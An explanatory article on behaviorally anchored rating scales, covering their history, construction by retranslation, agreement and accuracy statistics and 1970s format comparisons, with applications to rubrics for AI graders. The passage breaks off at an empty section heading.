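# Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales and Level-by-Level Scoring Rubrics for AI Graders

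## What is a behaviorally anchored rating scale?

A behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS) is a numbered scale for judging one aspect of a person's performance, with short examples of behavior beside some of the numbers. The rater compares what they saw with the examples and gives the number whose example comes closest. Each aspect is called a dimension, and an appraisal form normally has one scale per dimension. Industrial psychologists devised the method in 1963, mainly for appraising employees, and early papers call it a behavioral expectation scale. Language models that grade essays and chatbot answers now use very similar rubrics, so the old research on these scales is also useful for AI grading.

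The table compares a plain scale with an anchored one for one dimension of a nurse's work, handling a distressed patient. The example is invented.

| Score | Plain scale | Anchored scale: "this nurse could be expected to..." |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Excellent | sit down with a crying patient, find out that she fears the anesthetic, and fetch the anesthetist to talk to her |
| 6 | | |
| 5 | | ask a crying patient what is wrong and pass the answer on to the doctor |
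| 4 | | |
| 3 | | tell a crying patient that the doctor will come soon, and go back to the ward round |
| 2 | | |
| 1 | Poor | tell a crying patient that others on the ward are worse off |

Few raters will have seen a nurse do exactly these things. The wording "could be expected to" lets them judge instead whether the behavior would be in character for her. The method's older name, "behavioral expectation scales", reflects this wording.

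On the plain scale, two head nurses can watch the same conversation, both write "4", and mean different things. One means a nurse who does the job without complaints, while the other means an average nurse among the staff she has known, which she considers not good enough. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, a dissertation on rating department store managers, attributes the problem to the numbers having no concrete relation to behavior, so each rater has to supply one. Adjectives don't fully solve the problem. Finley describes an experiment by the psychologist Ghiselli in which people ranked fourteen adjectives for job success from best to worst, and they placed "satisfactory" anywhere from fifth to eleventh.

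Raters can also disagree about what the dimension covers. If the form gives only the title "handling of distressed patients", one rater may judge the nurse's tone of voice and another may judge whether the patient got help. Examples of behavior should in principle reduce both kinds of disagreement, because they show which behaviors belong to the dimension and what level of performance earns a 5.

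### The graphic rating scale of the 1920s

The anchored scale is usually contrasted with the graphic rating scale, which is a line or row of numbers for one dimension, marked only with numbers or short adjectives. In a current textbook chapter, *Performance Appraisal Part 1*, Brown gives a typical example in which communication skills are rated from "Poor (1)" to "Excellent (5)". The original graphic rating scale was more detailed than this.

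Shiina (2021), in *A Small Catalogue of Classical Rating Scales*, traces the graphic scale to the company of W. D. Scott around 1920. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in employment psychology*, describe it as a combination of two older forms. One was the "linear scale", a line from the least to the greatest amount of an ability, on which the rater made a check. The other was a set of descriptive phrases. The graphic scale put the phrases beneath the line to guide the rater, who could still mark any point between them. A clerk could then use a stencil to convert the mark into a number.

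Bingham and Freyd's advice on choosing phrases reads like an early argument for anchors. They wanted phrases that meant the same thing to all raters, and warned against "average", "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". They suggested "fastidious" instead of "extremely neat", and "slovenly" instead of "very careless in dress". These are still adjectives, but they are more descriptive than grades.

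Plain and anchored scales therefore differ by degree. A line with "fastidious" at one end and "slovenly" at the other has more description than a row of digits but less than the nurse scale above. Finley credits Hartshorne and May with scales based on descriptions of actual behavior as early as 1929. In 1963, Smith and Kendall contributed a procedure for collecting the examples and checking where each one belongs. Later experiments that compare an anchored scale with a "graphic" one may be comparing detailed text with no text, or with only slightly less detailed text.

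### Four kinds of anchor

An anchor is any text or example attached to a point on a scale to fix its meaning. The least detailed kind is a number or an adjective, such as "6" or "very good".

A level descriptor describes in general terms what work at one score looks like, while a specific behavioral example reports one thing that a person did or might do. Finley wrote both kinds for the dimension "rewarding and motivating employees". At the top of the scale, the general version describes a manager who looks for every opportunity to praise her employees. In the specific version, she tells someone who did a task better than expected, "That's a very good job, even better than I could have done." At the bottom, the general version describes a manager who takes her employees for granted and seldom praises them. In the specific version, she uses an employee's good suggestion without giving the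 employee credit.

Both kinds of anchor have drawbacks. "Seldom" and "every opportunity" leave the rater to decide how often the behavior must occur, so some of the adjective's vagueness remains. The specific example is clear about what happened but covers very little of what a manager does in a year. It also works poorly in the middle of the scale. In Finley's example of average performance, the manager sometimes tells her staff that they have done a good job when she leaves for the night. Finley noticed that an outstanding manager might well do that too, so a rater could reasonably say that the description fits her.

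The two kinds also got their positions on the seven-point scale differently. Finley assigned the general statements to points 6, 4 and 2. For the specific examples, supervisors in the company, who would also be doing the rating, rated how effective each behavior was. On this dimension, the "high" example, a manager giving a rather generous compliment, averaged 4.8, only a little above the midpoint.

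The most detailed kind of anchor is the exemplar, a complete piece of work with its score, such as an essay and the grade that experts gave it. Before the graphic scale, personnel psychology had a similar method, the man-to-man scale, which Scott devised around 1918 and the US Army used for rating officers. Its anchors were people. For each ability, the rater picked the best man he knew, the worst, an average one and two in between, then compared everyone else with these five. In Bingham and Freyd's illustration, the five men were worth 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points, from best to worst. These standards were concrete, but each rater chose his own five men, so a 20 from one rater need not have been equivalent to a 20 from another. According to Shiina, use of the scale declined quickly.

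In ordinary use, the term BARS also covers scales with level descriptors. Brown's example of a BARS for following procedures has "usually follows procedures" at 5 and "always follows procedures" at 8, which are level descriptors by the distinction above. Most rubrics for AI graders also contain level descriptors, so evidence about specific behavioral examples does not automatically apply to them.

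### Leniency, halo, reliability and accuracy

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything too high; severity is the opposite. Supervisors have many reasons to be lenient. Finley's list includes the fear of having to defend a bad rating face to face and the fact that poor subordinates reflect badly on their boss. Finley also cites a 1951 study by Taylor and Wherry that found higher ratings when the results would affect people's placement than when they were used only for research.

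Leniency is harder to measure than to define, because calling ratings "too high" requires a standard. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than twenty articles on rating quality and found that most used the midpoint of the scale, so raters counted as lenient if their average rating was above 4 on a seven-point scale. This assumes that the average employee deserves a 4, but a firm that selects and trains its people well is trying to make its average employee better than that.

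Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of someone affects the scores for separate dimensions. A head nurse who likes a colleague may give her high marks for record-keeping without having looked at the records. The usual sign is a high correlation between dimensions that ought to be fairly independent, though a nurse who is good at everything produces the same pattern. Researchers have measured halo with several statistics, and the choice of statistic can determine which rating format appears to have less of it. Saal and his co-authors had police sergeants rate their subordinates on a graphic scale and a "mixed standard" scale, which presents descriptions in shuffled order and asks whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each. For the same raters and officers, the graphic scale showed less halo when measured by the correlations between dimensions, but the mixed standard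 scale showed less when measured by the interaction between rater and ratee (roughly, whether particular raters favored particular people across all dimensions).

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings, or different raters, agree. Accuracy is how close ratings come to an independent standard, such as scores set by experts. People use ratings mostly where no better measure exists, so researchers have often been unable to measure accuracy and have reported reliability instead.

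Bingham and Freyd already saw the weakness of testing a rating by having the same judge repeat it. A judge who gives the same rating a month later may have learned nothing new in the meantime, or may want to hide that he was wrong the first time. They thought agreement between different judges was a better test, but only among judges who have the same relationship to the worker. They wrote that foremen may agree closely about their men, but the men's wives and fellow workers might still describe them differently.

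In an invented example, two raters score five nurses on the seven-point scale after a panel of experts has decided what score each nurse should get.

| Nurse | Rater A | Rater B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

A and B agree perfectly but are wrong about every nurse, and comparing their ratings with each other cannot reveal the errors. They are lenient with four of the five nurses. They also misunderstand the dimension in the same way, by rewarding a warm manner. As a result, they overrate nurses 2 and 3, who spoke kindly but did nothing about the problem, and underrate nurse 4, who was curt but got the patient's pain treated.

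Saal and colleagues cite 1975 work by Borman suggesting that training raters to avoid halo made them agree less with one another but rate more accurately. Some of their earlier agreement presumably came from sharing the same error.

A measure of accuracy is also only as good as the standard it uses. When Rugg compared the Army's ratings of intelligence with intelligence test scores, he found no relationship. Bingham and Freyd replied that this counted against the test as much as against the rating scale. Anyone whose AI grader disagrees with human graders can make the same argument about the human grades, and it is sometimes correct.

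### AI graders and the statistics of agreement

An AI grader is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that someone has prompted to score text against a rubric. Papers also call it an LLM judge (for "large language model") or an autorater. The prompt commonly describes each score, as the anchors do on an appraisal form. The terms for rating errors also apply fairly well to AI graders, which can score everything too high or let fluent prose raise the score for factual correctness. The explanations for those errors apply less well. Dread of the appraisal interview can make a human rater lenient, but a language model doesn't face one, so if it is lenient there must be another cause. Two runs of one model can also agree for the same bad reason as raters A and B.

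Studies of human and AI graders report agreement with several statistics. Each statistic below equals 1 when A is compared with B. The values below compare A with the experts.

- Correlation (Pearson's r) measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.70. It ignores leniency altogether: a rater who added one point to every expert score would get a perfect 1.0 without matching any of them.
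- Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size and compares the total with what chance would produce, so that 0 means chance level and 1 perfect agreement. A's average squared error is 2.2, against 5 if one paired the two sets of scores at random, which gives 1 − 2.2/5 = 0.56. The rater who is always one point too high would get 0.80.
- Krippendorff's alpha also sets observed disagreement against chance, but it can handle any number of raters and missing scores. With squared differences it is 0.56 here as well.
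- Kendall's tau looks only at order. Of the ten possible pairs of nurses, A puts eight in the experts' order and reverses two, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.
- F1 applies to yes-or-no decisions. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of A's passes that deserved to pass) and recall (the share of deserving cases that A passed). If 5 is the pass mark, A passes three nurses, one of them rightly, and misses one of the two who deserved it, for an F1 of 0.40.

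The same five scores look tolerable or poor depending on the statistic. A correlation of 0.70 in one study and a kappa of 0.56 in another may come from equally good graders.

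## How is an anchored scale built?

Smith and Kendall published their five-step procedure in 1963, in a paper called *Retranslation of Expectations*. The people who will use the scale write it in the language of their own workplace, and a second group checks that it understands the wording the same way.

1. Future users of the scale name the dimensions of the job and define each one.
2. They write examples of good, middling and poor behavior for each dimension.
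3. A second group gets the examples in mixed order, without the writers' labels, and assigns each one to a dimension. The developers drop examples that this group places inconsistently.
4. Judges rate how effective the behavior in each surviving example is, usually on a scale of five to nine points.
5. Examples on which the judges agree closely become anchors, and each one goes at the point of its average rating.

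### Dimensions and incidents

Finley cites a 1970 complaint by Campbell and three co-authors that psychologists tend to impose their own beliefs about a job on the people who have to observe it. A psychologist might propose "empathy" as a dimension where a head nurse would say "handling distressed patients". The two differ because a nurse can feel sympathy for a patient and still fail to fetch the anesthetist.

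Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, can also help separate the dimensions. In *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, Sprecher (1965) used it to split a broad rating of engineers into components while developing scales of Smith and Kendall's type.

The examples start out as critical incidents, which are short reports of something a worker did that was notably effective or ineffective. The psychologist Flanagan set out the method in *The critical incident technique* (1954), and according to Finley it began in the military during the Second World War. The writer has to describe what happened, such as "she sat down with a crying patient and found out that she feared the anesthetic," rather than give an opinion of the nurse, such as "she is wonderful with frightened patients."

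People find anchored scales hard to build. Finley quotes Smith, who reported in the 1970s that outside the military it had become necessary "to use broad generalizations", which lost the method's emphasis on observation.

Finley reversed the first two steps when he built scales for department store managers. Supervisors described incidents before anyone had mentioned dimensions, and he sorted the incidents into tentative categories. Other supervisors then criticized the categories and supplied more incidents. This produced 18 dimensions, each with at least three incidents, covering very effective, moderate and ineffective performance. Starting from incidents makes a form less likely to include a dimension for which nobody can remember any behavior.

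### Retranslation

Retranslation is named after a way of checking translations. To test a French version of an English questionnaire, someone who hasn't seen the original translates the French back into English, and differences between the two English texts point to mistakes. For an anchored scale, the writers produce examples of a dimension, and new judges try to identify the dimension from the examples.

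Finley mailed the supervisors the dimension definitions and the list of incidents. They sorted each incident into a dimension and rated its effectiveness from 1 to 7. He kept an incident only if at least 80% of the supervisors chose the intended dimension and their effectiveness ratings were fairly close. He dropped seven of the 18 dimensions because the supervisors confused them with others or because the dimensions lacked suitable examples along the scale.

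This check was weaker than the 80% figure suggests. To save work, Finley divided the dimensions at random into two lists and gave each judge only one list. The check therefore couldn't detect overlap between dimensions on different lists, as "planning and organizing" and "effective use of employees" may have been.

Having few judges can also let an ambiguous example pass by chance. Finley's averages appear to come from ten or eleven judges per dimension. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of choosing the intended dimension for a somewhat ambiguous example. With ten judges, the example has a 38% chance of reaching the 80% cutoff. With 20 judges, the chance falls to 24%, which is still high for an example that should fail.

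### A worked example with 20 judges

In this invented example, 20 nurses judge six incidents that the writers intended for "handling distressed patients". The other dimensions on the form include "giving medication" and "record-keeping". Each judge assigns every incident to a dimension and rates its effectiveness from 1 to 7. An incident is kept if at least 80% of the judges (16 of 20) choose the intended dimension and the standard deviation (SD) of its ratings is no more than 1.0. The SD measures how far ratings typically lie from their average.

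| Incident | Share choosing the intended dimension | Mean rating | SD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found out that a crying patient feared the anesthetic and fetched the anesthetist | 100% | 6.7 | 0.47 | kept |
| Asked a crying patient what was wrong and told the doctor | 85% | 5.0 | 0.73 | kept |
| Told a crying patient that the doctor would come soon and went back to the ward round | 90% | 2.8 | 0.83 | kept |
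| Told a crying patient that others were worse off | 95% | 1.3 | 0.57 | kept |
| Found that a crying patient had missed her painkiller, gave it and noted it on the chart | 55% | 6.0 | 0.65 | dropped |
| Held a crying patient's hand for a minute and left without asking what was wrong | 90% | 4.0 | 1.30 | dropped |

Rounded to whole numbers, the four survivors give a scale with anchors at 7, 5, 3 and 1.

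The judges agree that the nurse who found the missed painkiller did well, so the standard deviation alone would not show a problem with the incident. But nine of them assign it to dimensions other than distress, six to medication and three to record-keeping. Used as an anchor, it would encourage raters to reward care with medicines when they score distress.

The hand-holding incident has the opposite problem. Almost everyone agrees on the dimension, but three judges rate the incident 2, four rate it 3, six rate it 4, four rate it 5 and three rate it 6. Presumably some value the kindness, while others think the nurse should have asked a question. Dropping the incident leaves the scale with no incident at 4.

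### Why the middle is often empty

The gap at 4 exists partly because ratings can't go above 7 or below 1, which limits how much judges can disagree about an example whose average is near either end. If 20 judges average 6.7, the standard deviation can't exceed 1.34, with nineteen 7s and one 1. If they average 4, it can reach 3.08, with ten 7s and ten 1s.

In general, on a scale from L to H with k judges and a mean of M, the largest possible variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

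(H − M)(M − L) × k/(k − 1).

The largest possible variance is 1.8 at a mean of 6.7 and about 9.5 at a mean of 4. A cutoff of 1.0 is 56% of that maximum for the top example but only 11% for the middle one, so the same rule is much stricter in the middle of the scale than at the ends.

Hauenstein, Brown and Sinclair criticized the standard deviation rule on these grounds in 2010. They proposed replacing it with a_wg, an agreement index that Brown and Hauenstein had published in 2005. The index is 1 minus twice the ratio of the ratings' variance to the largest variance possible at their mean, so 1 means perfect agreement. In the nurse example, holding a patient's hand and telling a patient that others are worse off both score 0.64, although the second passed the old rule easily.

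The a_wg index compares examples more fairly, but it doesn't make the hand-holding incident a good anchor. Raters need to know which score an example stands for. If the judges put an example anywhere from 2 to 6, raters will probably disagree about it just as much, whichever index the developer uses. A developer who uses a_wg should still look at the raw spread of the judges' ratings, and may do better to find a clearer example of a 4.

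Clear examples of a middling score such as 4 are scarce, because a critical incident is by definition notably good or bad. *Developing Behavior-Based Rating Scales for Performance Assessments* (Paul, Graef and Saathoff, 2012), a guide for people who evaluate training, recommends asking experts for middling examples directly, with questions such as what an average performer might do and what a mediocre job looked like.

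Finley's results show that the middle of the scale needn't be empty. All 11 retained dimensions had a middle anchor, with averages between 3.5 and 4.72. On six of them, the middle anchor had a smaller standard deviation than the high and low anchors. For "sales", every judge gave the middle example a 4. However, Finley excluded dimensions without suitable anchors spread along the scale, so any dimension with nothing usable in the middle would be missing from these results.

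His scales were emptier at the ends. The highest anchor on any dimension had a mean rating of 5.9 and the lowest 1.72, so a rater who wanted to give a 7 or a 1 had no example of either.

### What "could be expected to" requires of the rater

Before adding an incident to the form, the developers reword it from the past tense to "could be expected to", so that a rater needn't have seen that exact behavior. The rater then has to predict, from what they did see, how the person would behave in the situations on the form. Suppose a head nurse saw a colleague notice a patient trembling before a scan and stay with him until it began. None of the anchors mentions a scan, so she has to decide whether a nurse who does this would also ask a crying patient what was wrong (a 5) or would go further and fetch the anesthetist (a 7). Two raters who saw the same event can differ on that prediction.

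Paul and colleagues advise against behaviorally anchored scales for this reason. They also describe the behavioral summary scale, which uses level descriptors. The rater picks the description that fits best and doesn't have to predict behavior they haven't seen.

Paul and colleagues warn against writing a scale's descriptions so that the "poor" level covers how often something happens and the "good" level covers how well it is done, because a rater then can't place someone who does it often but badly. They also recommend having a new group of experts rate each description on a scale that has only short labels, and keeping the descriptions on which the experts agree well enough. This check is much like Smith and Kendall's fourth step, and it also works for an AI grader's rubric.

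To guard against loose inference, Smith and Kendall asked raters to write down what they had observed and place these notes on the scale beside the printed examples. The head nurse might write "stayed with a trembling patient until his scan, May 3" at about 6. Her superior could then see what the score was based on, which a 6 alone would not show, and might argue that staying with a patient deserves a 5.

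In *Behavioral expectations*, Zedeck, Jacobs and Kafry checked whether examples that raters contributed in this way adequately supported their scores. They also developed two forms of a scale for rating college instructors and intended the forms to be interchangeable. When 95 undergraduates used them, the ratings from the two forms had similar averages and variances on each dimension. This suggests that the method can produce more than one usable set of anchors for a job, although similar averages don't guarantee that each instructor would get the same score on both forms.

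### Behavioral observation scales

On a behavioral observation scale, the rater reports how often each listed behavior occurred. For the nurse, one item might be "asks crying patients what is wrong", scored from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). The total score is the sum of the item scores. Most items describe desirable behaviors, so any harmful one, such as telling patients that others are worse off, has to be scored in reverse.

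Paul and colleagues advise developers to put only one behavior in each item and to leave out words about frequency. The item "Often comforts patients and informs the doctor" breaks both rules. A rater can't tell what answering "sometimes" would mean when the item already includes "often", or how to rate a nurse who comforts patients but never informs the doctor.

Latham and Wexley, two advocates of behavioral observation scales, claimed that these are easier for raters to use than anchored or graphic scales because raters only have to observe and record behavior, not make complex judgments about performance. *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* disputes this, citing research that judgments about a person's traits shape which behaviors people recall. A head nurse who fills in the form at the end of the year has no tally of how often a nurse asked crying patients what was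 wrong. If she thinks of the nurse as caring, she may remember her as "almost always" asking. The format avoids the prediction that "could be expected to" requires, but it relies heavily on memory unless raters keep records during the year.

### Mixed standard scales

The mixed standard scale, which Saal and colleagues tried with police sergeants, has a high, an average and a low description for each dimension. The rater marks whether the person is better than each description, fits it or is worse. The descriptions are shuffled so that it is harder to notice which three belong together. Finley describes a 1972 study in which Blanz and Ghiselli wanted to reduce leniency by hiding the score that the rater's answers would produce. For diligence, their high description began "A real workhorse", and their low one began "He has a touch of laziness".

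If the rater is consistent, the three answers can combine in only seven ways.

| Compared with the high description | Compared with the average description | Compared with the low description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | better | better | 7 |
| fits | better | better | 6 |
| worse | better | better | 5 |
| worse | fits | better | 4 |
| worse | worse | better | 3 |
| worse | worse | fits | 2 |
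| worse | worse | worse | 1 |

Other combinations are contradictory, as when a rater marks a man as better than the high description but worse than the average one. Blanz and Ghiselli treated such answers as errors of judgment, while Finley thought the rater might have misread a description or put a mark in the wrong place. When a man was marked better than the high description, worse than the average one and better than the low one, Blanz and Ghiselli gave him a 3. Finley gave him a 5, halfway between the 7 and the 3 that would result from correcting one conflicting answer or the other.

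The contradictions can help identify careless ratings, which can't be detected from a single set of scores on an ordinary scale. In his doctoral research, Blanz grouped workers by how many contradictions their ratings contained. The ratings with fewer contradictions correlated significantly better with the workers' test scores.

The number of contradictions depends on how they are counted. Finley's ratings of "accuracy of work" contained 39 errors per 100 answers when compared with the seven combinations above, but only 6 when the expected combinations were derived from the raters' own answers. A developer who uses contradictions to discard ratings could therefore discard many or few.

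### The cost, and a cheaper source of examples

Finley's project gives a rough sense of how much work this takes. His 28 raters (23 district and 5 regional supervisors) also helped develop the scales. There were two rounds of interviews before the retranslation, which was done by mail. The list had 18 dimensions with at least three incidents each, so even half of it required a supervisor to sort at least 27 incidents, rate the effectiveness of each, and rate the importance of nine dimensions, for a total of at least 63 judgments. The finished scales had 33 anchors on 11 dimensions.

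It also took too long. The scales with specific examples weren't ready by the company's deadline for the first ratings, so supervisors could use them only in the second round. Finley produced his level descriptors much faster by adding positive or negative qualifiers to each dimension's definition, which needed no panel of judges.

Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, looked for a cheaper source of examples for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. Working for the Educational Testing Service, they wrote 12 questions to assess four social skills and put them to 68 people on an online crowdsourcing platform. The respondents described critical incidents, which the team used to build the scales. They concluded that the answers were good enough for this purpose.

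This makes examples easier to collect, but it doesn't show that interviewers would score candidates as well with these scales as with scales built from experts' examples. The method also suits interviews better than it suits most jobs. Many people online can answer an interview question about social skills, but few could describe how a good nurse handles a patient before surgery. In an interview, the anchor and the candidate's response also answer the same question, so the interviewer can compare them directly instead of predicting how the candidate would behave in another situation.

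## Did anchored scales produce more reliable or more accurate ratings than plain ones?

Studies comparing anchored scales with plain ones mostly found small differences that didn't consistently favor either format. Anchored scales were sometimes slightly more reliable. There is much less evidence on accuracy, because the main comparisons of the 1970s had no independent standard to check the ratings against. Researchers instead measured leniency, halo and the spread of scores, and assumed that ratings that did better on these measures were more accurate.

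In the usual study, raters judged people on two or more forms, and the researcher calculated the same few statistics for each. A form counted as better if it had lower average ratings, weaker correlations between dimensions, more spread between the people rated and closer agreement between raters.

### Rating errors as a measure of quality

Saal and colleagues listed the measures used in 22 papers from 1975 to 1977, nearly all of which compared rating formats or other treatments, such as rater training. They found four ways of calculating halo, three for leniency, five for agreement between raters, and a total of four for central tendency and range restriction, which researchers often confused. Range restriction is the clustering of a rater's scores around any point on the scale, including a high one, while central tendency is clustering around the midpoint.

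In their study of police sergeants, Saal and his co-authors compared the graphic scale with the mixed standard scale in 16 ways, some by statistical test and some by judgment. The graphic scale did better on nine, the mixed standard scale did better on five, and two showed no difference. The average rating counted once in favor of each scale, because ratings on the mixed standard scale averaged closer to the midpoint, which was treated as less leniency but more central tendency.

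An average can also hide differences between raters. If half the head nurses in a hospital give everyone a 6 and the other half give everyone a 2, the average is 4, and comparing it with the midpoint shows neither leniency nor severity. A much less common test checks whether raters' averages differ by more than chance would explain. It would detect this split, but it would miss the leniency if every head nurse gave everyone a 6.

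Anchors also complicate comparisons of leniency. Saal and colleagues point out that raters may not see a scale's middle number as its midpoint, for instance when four of its anchors are negative and only one is positive. Suppose the anchor beside the 4 describes a nurse who ignores a crying patient. A rater who follows the anchors will give most nurses a 5 or more, and the form will look lenient even though the rater has not been generous.

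In eight of the 22 papers, many raters judged a single person, as when a class rates its instructor. A high average could then mean that the students were lenient or that the instructor was excellent, and similar scores on every dimension could reflect a halo effect or a consistently good teacher. Keaveny and McGann's 1975 comparison of anchored and graphic scales used this design, with students rating faculty. Such a study can show whether one form produces higher ratings than another, but not which form's ratings are more accurate. Saal and colleagues warned that results from this design could be misleading.

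Agreement between raters is a doubtful measure too, because raters can share a bias. *Pay for Performance* (1991), the National Research Council's review of research on appraisal and merit pay, describes a 1971 study by Kavanagh and colleagues. Each middle manager's superior and two subordinates rated him on personality traits and on job functions such as planning. The raters agreed more about the traits, but those ratings also contained more halo. A shared general liking or dislike for the manager could have produced both results.

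Later researchers tested whether leniency and halo predict inaccuracy, using performances for which they had a standard to compare the ratings against. Gorman (2021), in a presentation on the history of rating formats, cites several studies from the 1980s that found only a weak relationship, and sometimes found that raters with more "error" were more accurate. He also cites Balzer and Sulsky (1992), who concluded that the various measures of halo do not correlate strongly with one another or with accuracy. This is probably partly because real abilities are correlated, so the usual statistics show halo even in accurate ratings.

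### Cronbach's four components of accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires both a standard and a way to describe how the ratings differ from it. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided a rater's total error into four parts. Below, e<sub>ij</sub> is the rating of person i on dimension j minus the experts' score, ē is the average of all the errors, ē<sub>i</sub> is the average error for person i, and ē<sub>j</sub> is the average error on dimension j.

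| Component | Formula | What the rater has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | ē² | the overall level of the scores |
| Differential elevation | average over people of (ē<sub>i</sub> − ē)² | how far each person's overall score is above or below the others' |
| Stereotype accuracy | average over dimensions of (ē<sub>j</sub> − ē)² | which dimensions the group as a whole is better or worse at |
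| Differential accuracy | average over all scores of (e<sub>ij</sub> − ē<sub>i</sub> − ē<sub>j</sub> + ē)² | each person's own strengths and weaknesses |

Smaller values are better for all four, even though two have "accuracy" in their names. The four add up to the average squared error.

In this invented example, two raters score two nurses on two dimensions, using a seven-point scale.

| Nurse and dimension | Experts | Rater C | Rater D |
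|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1, distressed patients | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Nurse 1, record-keeping | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Nurse 2, distressed patients | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Nurse 2, record-keeping | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Rater C's errors, from top to bottom, are 3, 0, 0 and 1. They average 1, so elevation is 1² = 1. The average error is 1.5 for nurse 1 and 0.5 for nurse 2. Each is half a point from the overall average, so differential elevation is 0.5² = 0.25. The average errors on the two dimensions are also 1.5 and 0.5, so stereotype accuracy is 0.25 too. Subtracting the overall average and each nurse's and dimension's deviation from it leaves errors of 1, −1, −1 and 1. Differential accuracy is the average of their squares, which is 1.

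| Component | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Differential elevation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| Average squared error | 2.50 | 7.00 |

D is much less accurate than C because D reverses each nurse's strengths and weaknesses. Using D's ratings, the hospital would send nurse 1 on a course in record-keeping, which she already does well, and would not address the way she upsets patients. Yet D is the better rater by the measures in most format studies. D averages exactly 4, uses more of the scale and separates the dimensions clearly, while C averages 5.5, well above the midpoint, and gives each nurse the same score on both dimensions, which looks like complete halo.

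The components also matter for different decisions. A hospital choosing one nurse to promote needs low differential elevation. It can ignore elevation, because a rater who adds a point to everyone's score leaves the order unchanged. Stereotype accuracy helps when a hospital decides what to teach a whole ward. Feedback to one nurse depends mostly on differential accuracy. Specific examples might help with some of these but not others, so a gain in one component can fail to show up in a single accuracy figure.

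### The main comparisons

A scale of Smith and Kendall's type differs from an ordinary form in both its anchors and its dimensions, which come from people who know the job. Comparing it with an off-the-shelf form therefore doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Burnaska and Hollmann (1974), in *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, separated them by using three formats: a full anchored scale, the same dimensions without anchors, and a scale with dimensions chosen in advance. Thirty graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another in their first year.

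Leniency and one kind of halo appeared on all three formats. There was some evidence that the dimensions from the Smith-Kendall procedure reduced leniency and increased the share of the variance due to differences between the professors. But the form without anchors used the same dimensions, so these improvements should be credited to the dimensions, not the anchors. *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, a master's thesis (Byerly, 2021), cites the study as evidence that behaviorally anchored scales reduce leniency. This may be true of the whole procedure, but the study doesn't show that the anchors were responsible.

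Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, used nearly the same design in a workplace. Twenty-three US Navy officers rated their subordinate officers on anchored scales, on scales with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors, and on scales for personality traits. The study measured leniency, halo, agreement between raters and how well the ratings distinguished between the subordinates. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of the four measures, but format never accounted for more than 5% of the variance in any measure.

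Five percent is a larger effect than it sounds. If two equal groups of raters used different forms, and the form explained 5% of the variance in their leniency, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.46 standard deviations, which would be a worthwhile improvement. However, 5% was the largest effect Borman and Dunnette found, and it was for a measure only weakly related to accuracy.

In another study, anchors did some harm. For *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, Borman and Vallon (1974) had pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rate 24 groups of nurses on an anchored scale developed elsewhere and a simpler scale with numbers only. They varied the order of the scales so that it would not favor either one. With the anchored scale, the supervisors agreed slightly better and felt slightly more confident, but their ratings were significantly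 more lenient and they were less able to distinguish between nurses. Borman and Vallon suspected that the anchored scale did worse in these ways because the supervisors had not helped to write it and some of its anchors didn't suit the new hospitals.

Which result matters more depends on how a hospital uses the ratings. The simple scale looks better for choosing whom to promote, since it separated the nurses more clearly, but closer agreement between supervisors may be more useful for defending a rating to a nurse who disputes it. The supervisors' confidence shouldn't count for much, because people can be confident in a wrong rating.

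The result most favorable to anchored scales comes from a larger 1973 study by Campbell and colleagues, which the National Research Council describes. Store managers and assistant store managers rated 537 managers in one company's department stores. They used anchored scales and also a form with the same dimensions on which they marked how often each behavior occurred, much as on a behavioral observation scale. Ratings on the anchored scales showed less leniency and halo and distinguished better between dimensions. The managers also felt that building the scales had taught them which behaviors mattered in the job, although the work took a great deal of time. The study is evidence for anchored scales over frequency ratings, but it did not test a plain scale, which might have done just as well with the same dimensions.

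In two samples of industrial technicians, 74 people in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand, anchored scales were no better than global ratings, which ask for a general judgment, on any of the properties tested. These included halo, the spread of the ratings, their stability when raters repeated them, and their correlation with an outside criterion of performance. The outside criterion makes this comparison more relevant to accuracy than most. Global ratings had slightly higher correlations with the criterion and generally lower correlations between scales.

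Two other comparisons did not include plain scales. Dickinson and Zellinger compared anchored scales with mixed standard scales in 1980. According to Byerly, they judged the two equally good by the usual statistics but found that raters preferred the anchored scale because it helped with feedback and setting goals. Finley compared level descriptors with specific examples, and also tried his descriptors in shuffled order as a mixed standard scale. Every form he tested had anchors of some kind, so his results are relevant to which kind of anchor to write. Because supervisors used the specific examples only in the second round of ratings, a difference between the examples and the level descriptors could have come from practice in the first round.

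By the end of the decade, researchers were also criticizing the choice of raters. In *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, Ivancevich (1980) noted that many of the comparisons had used students and faculty, and only a handful of sound ones had used managers and their subordinates. Unlike managers, students rating a professor have no budget to divide and will not have to work with the professor after a bad review. Ivancevich compared the formats on sales personnel, but he used the same four measures as Borman and Dunnette, so his study extended the research to another workplace without testing accuracy.

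### Tests against a standard

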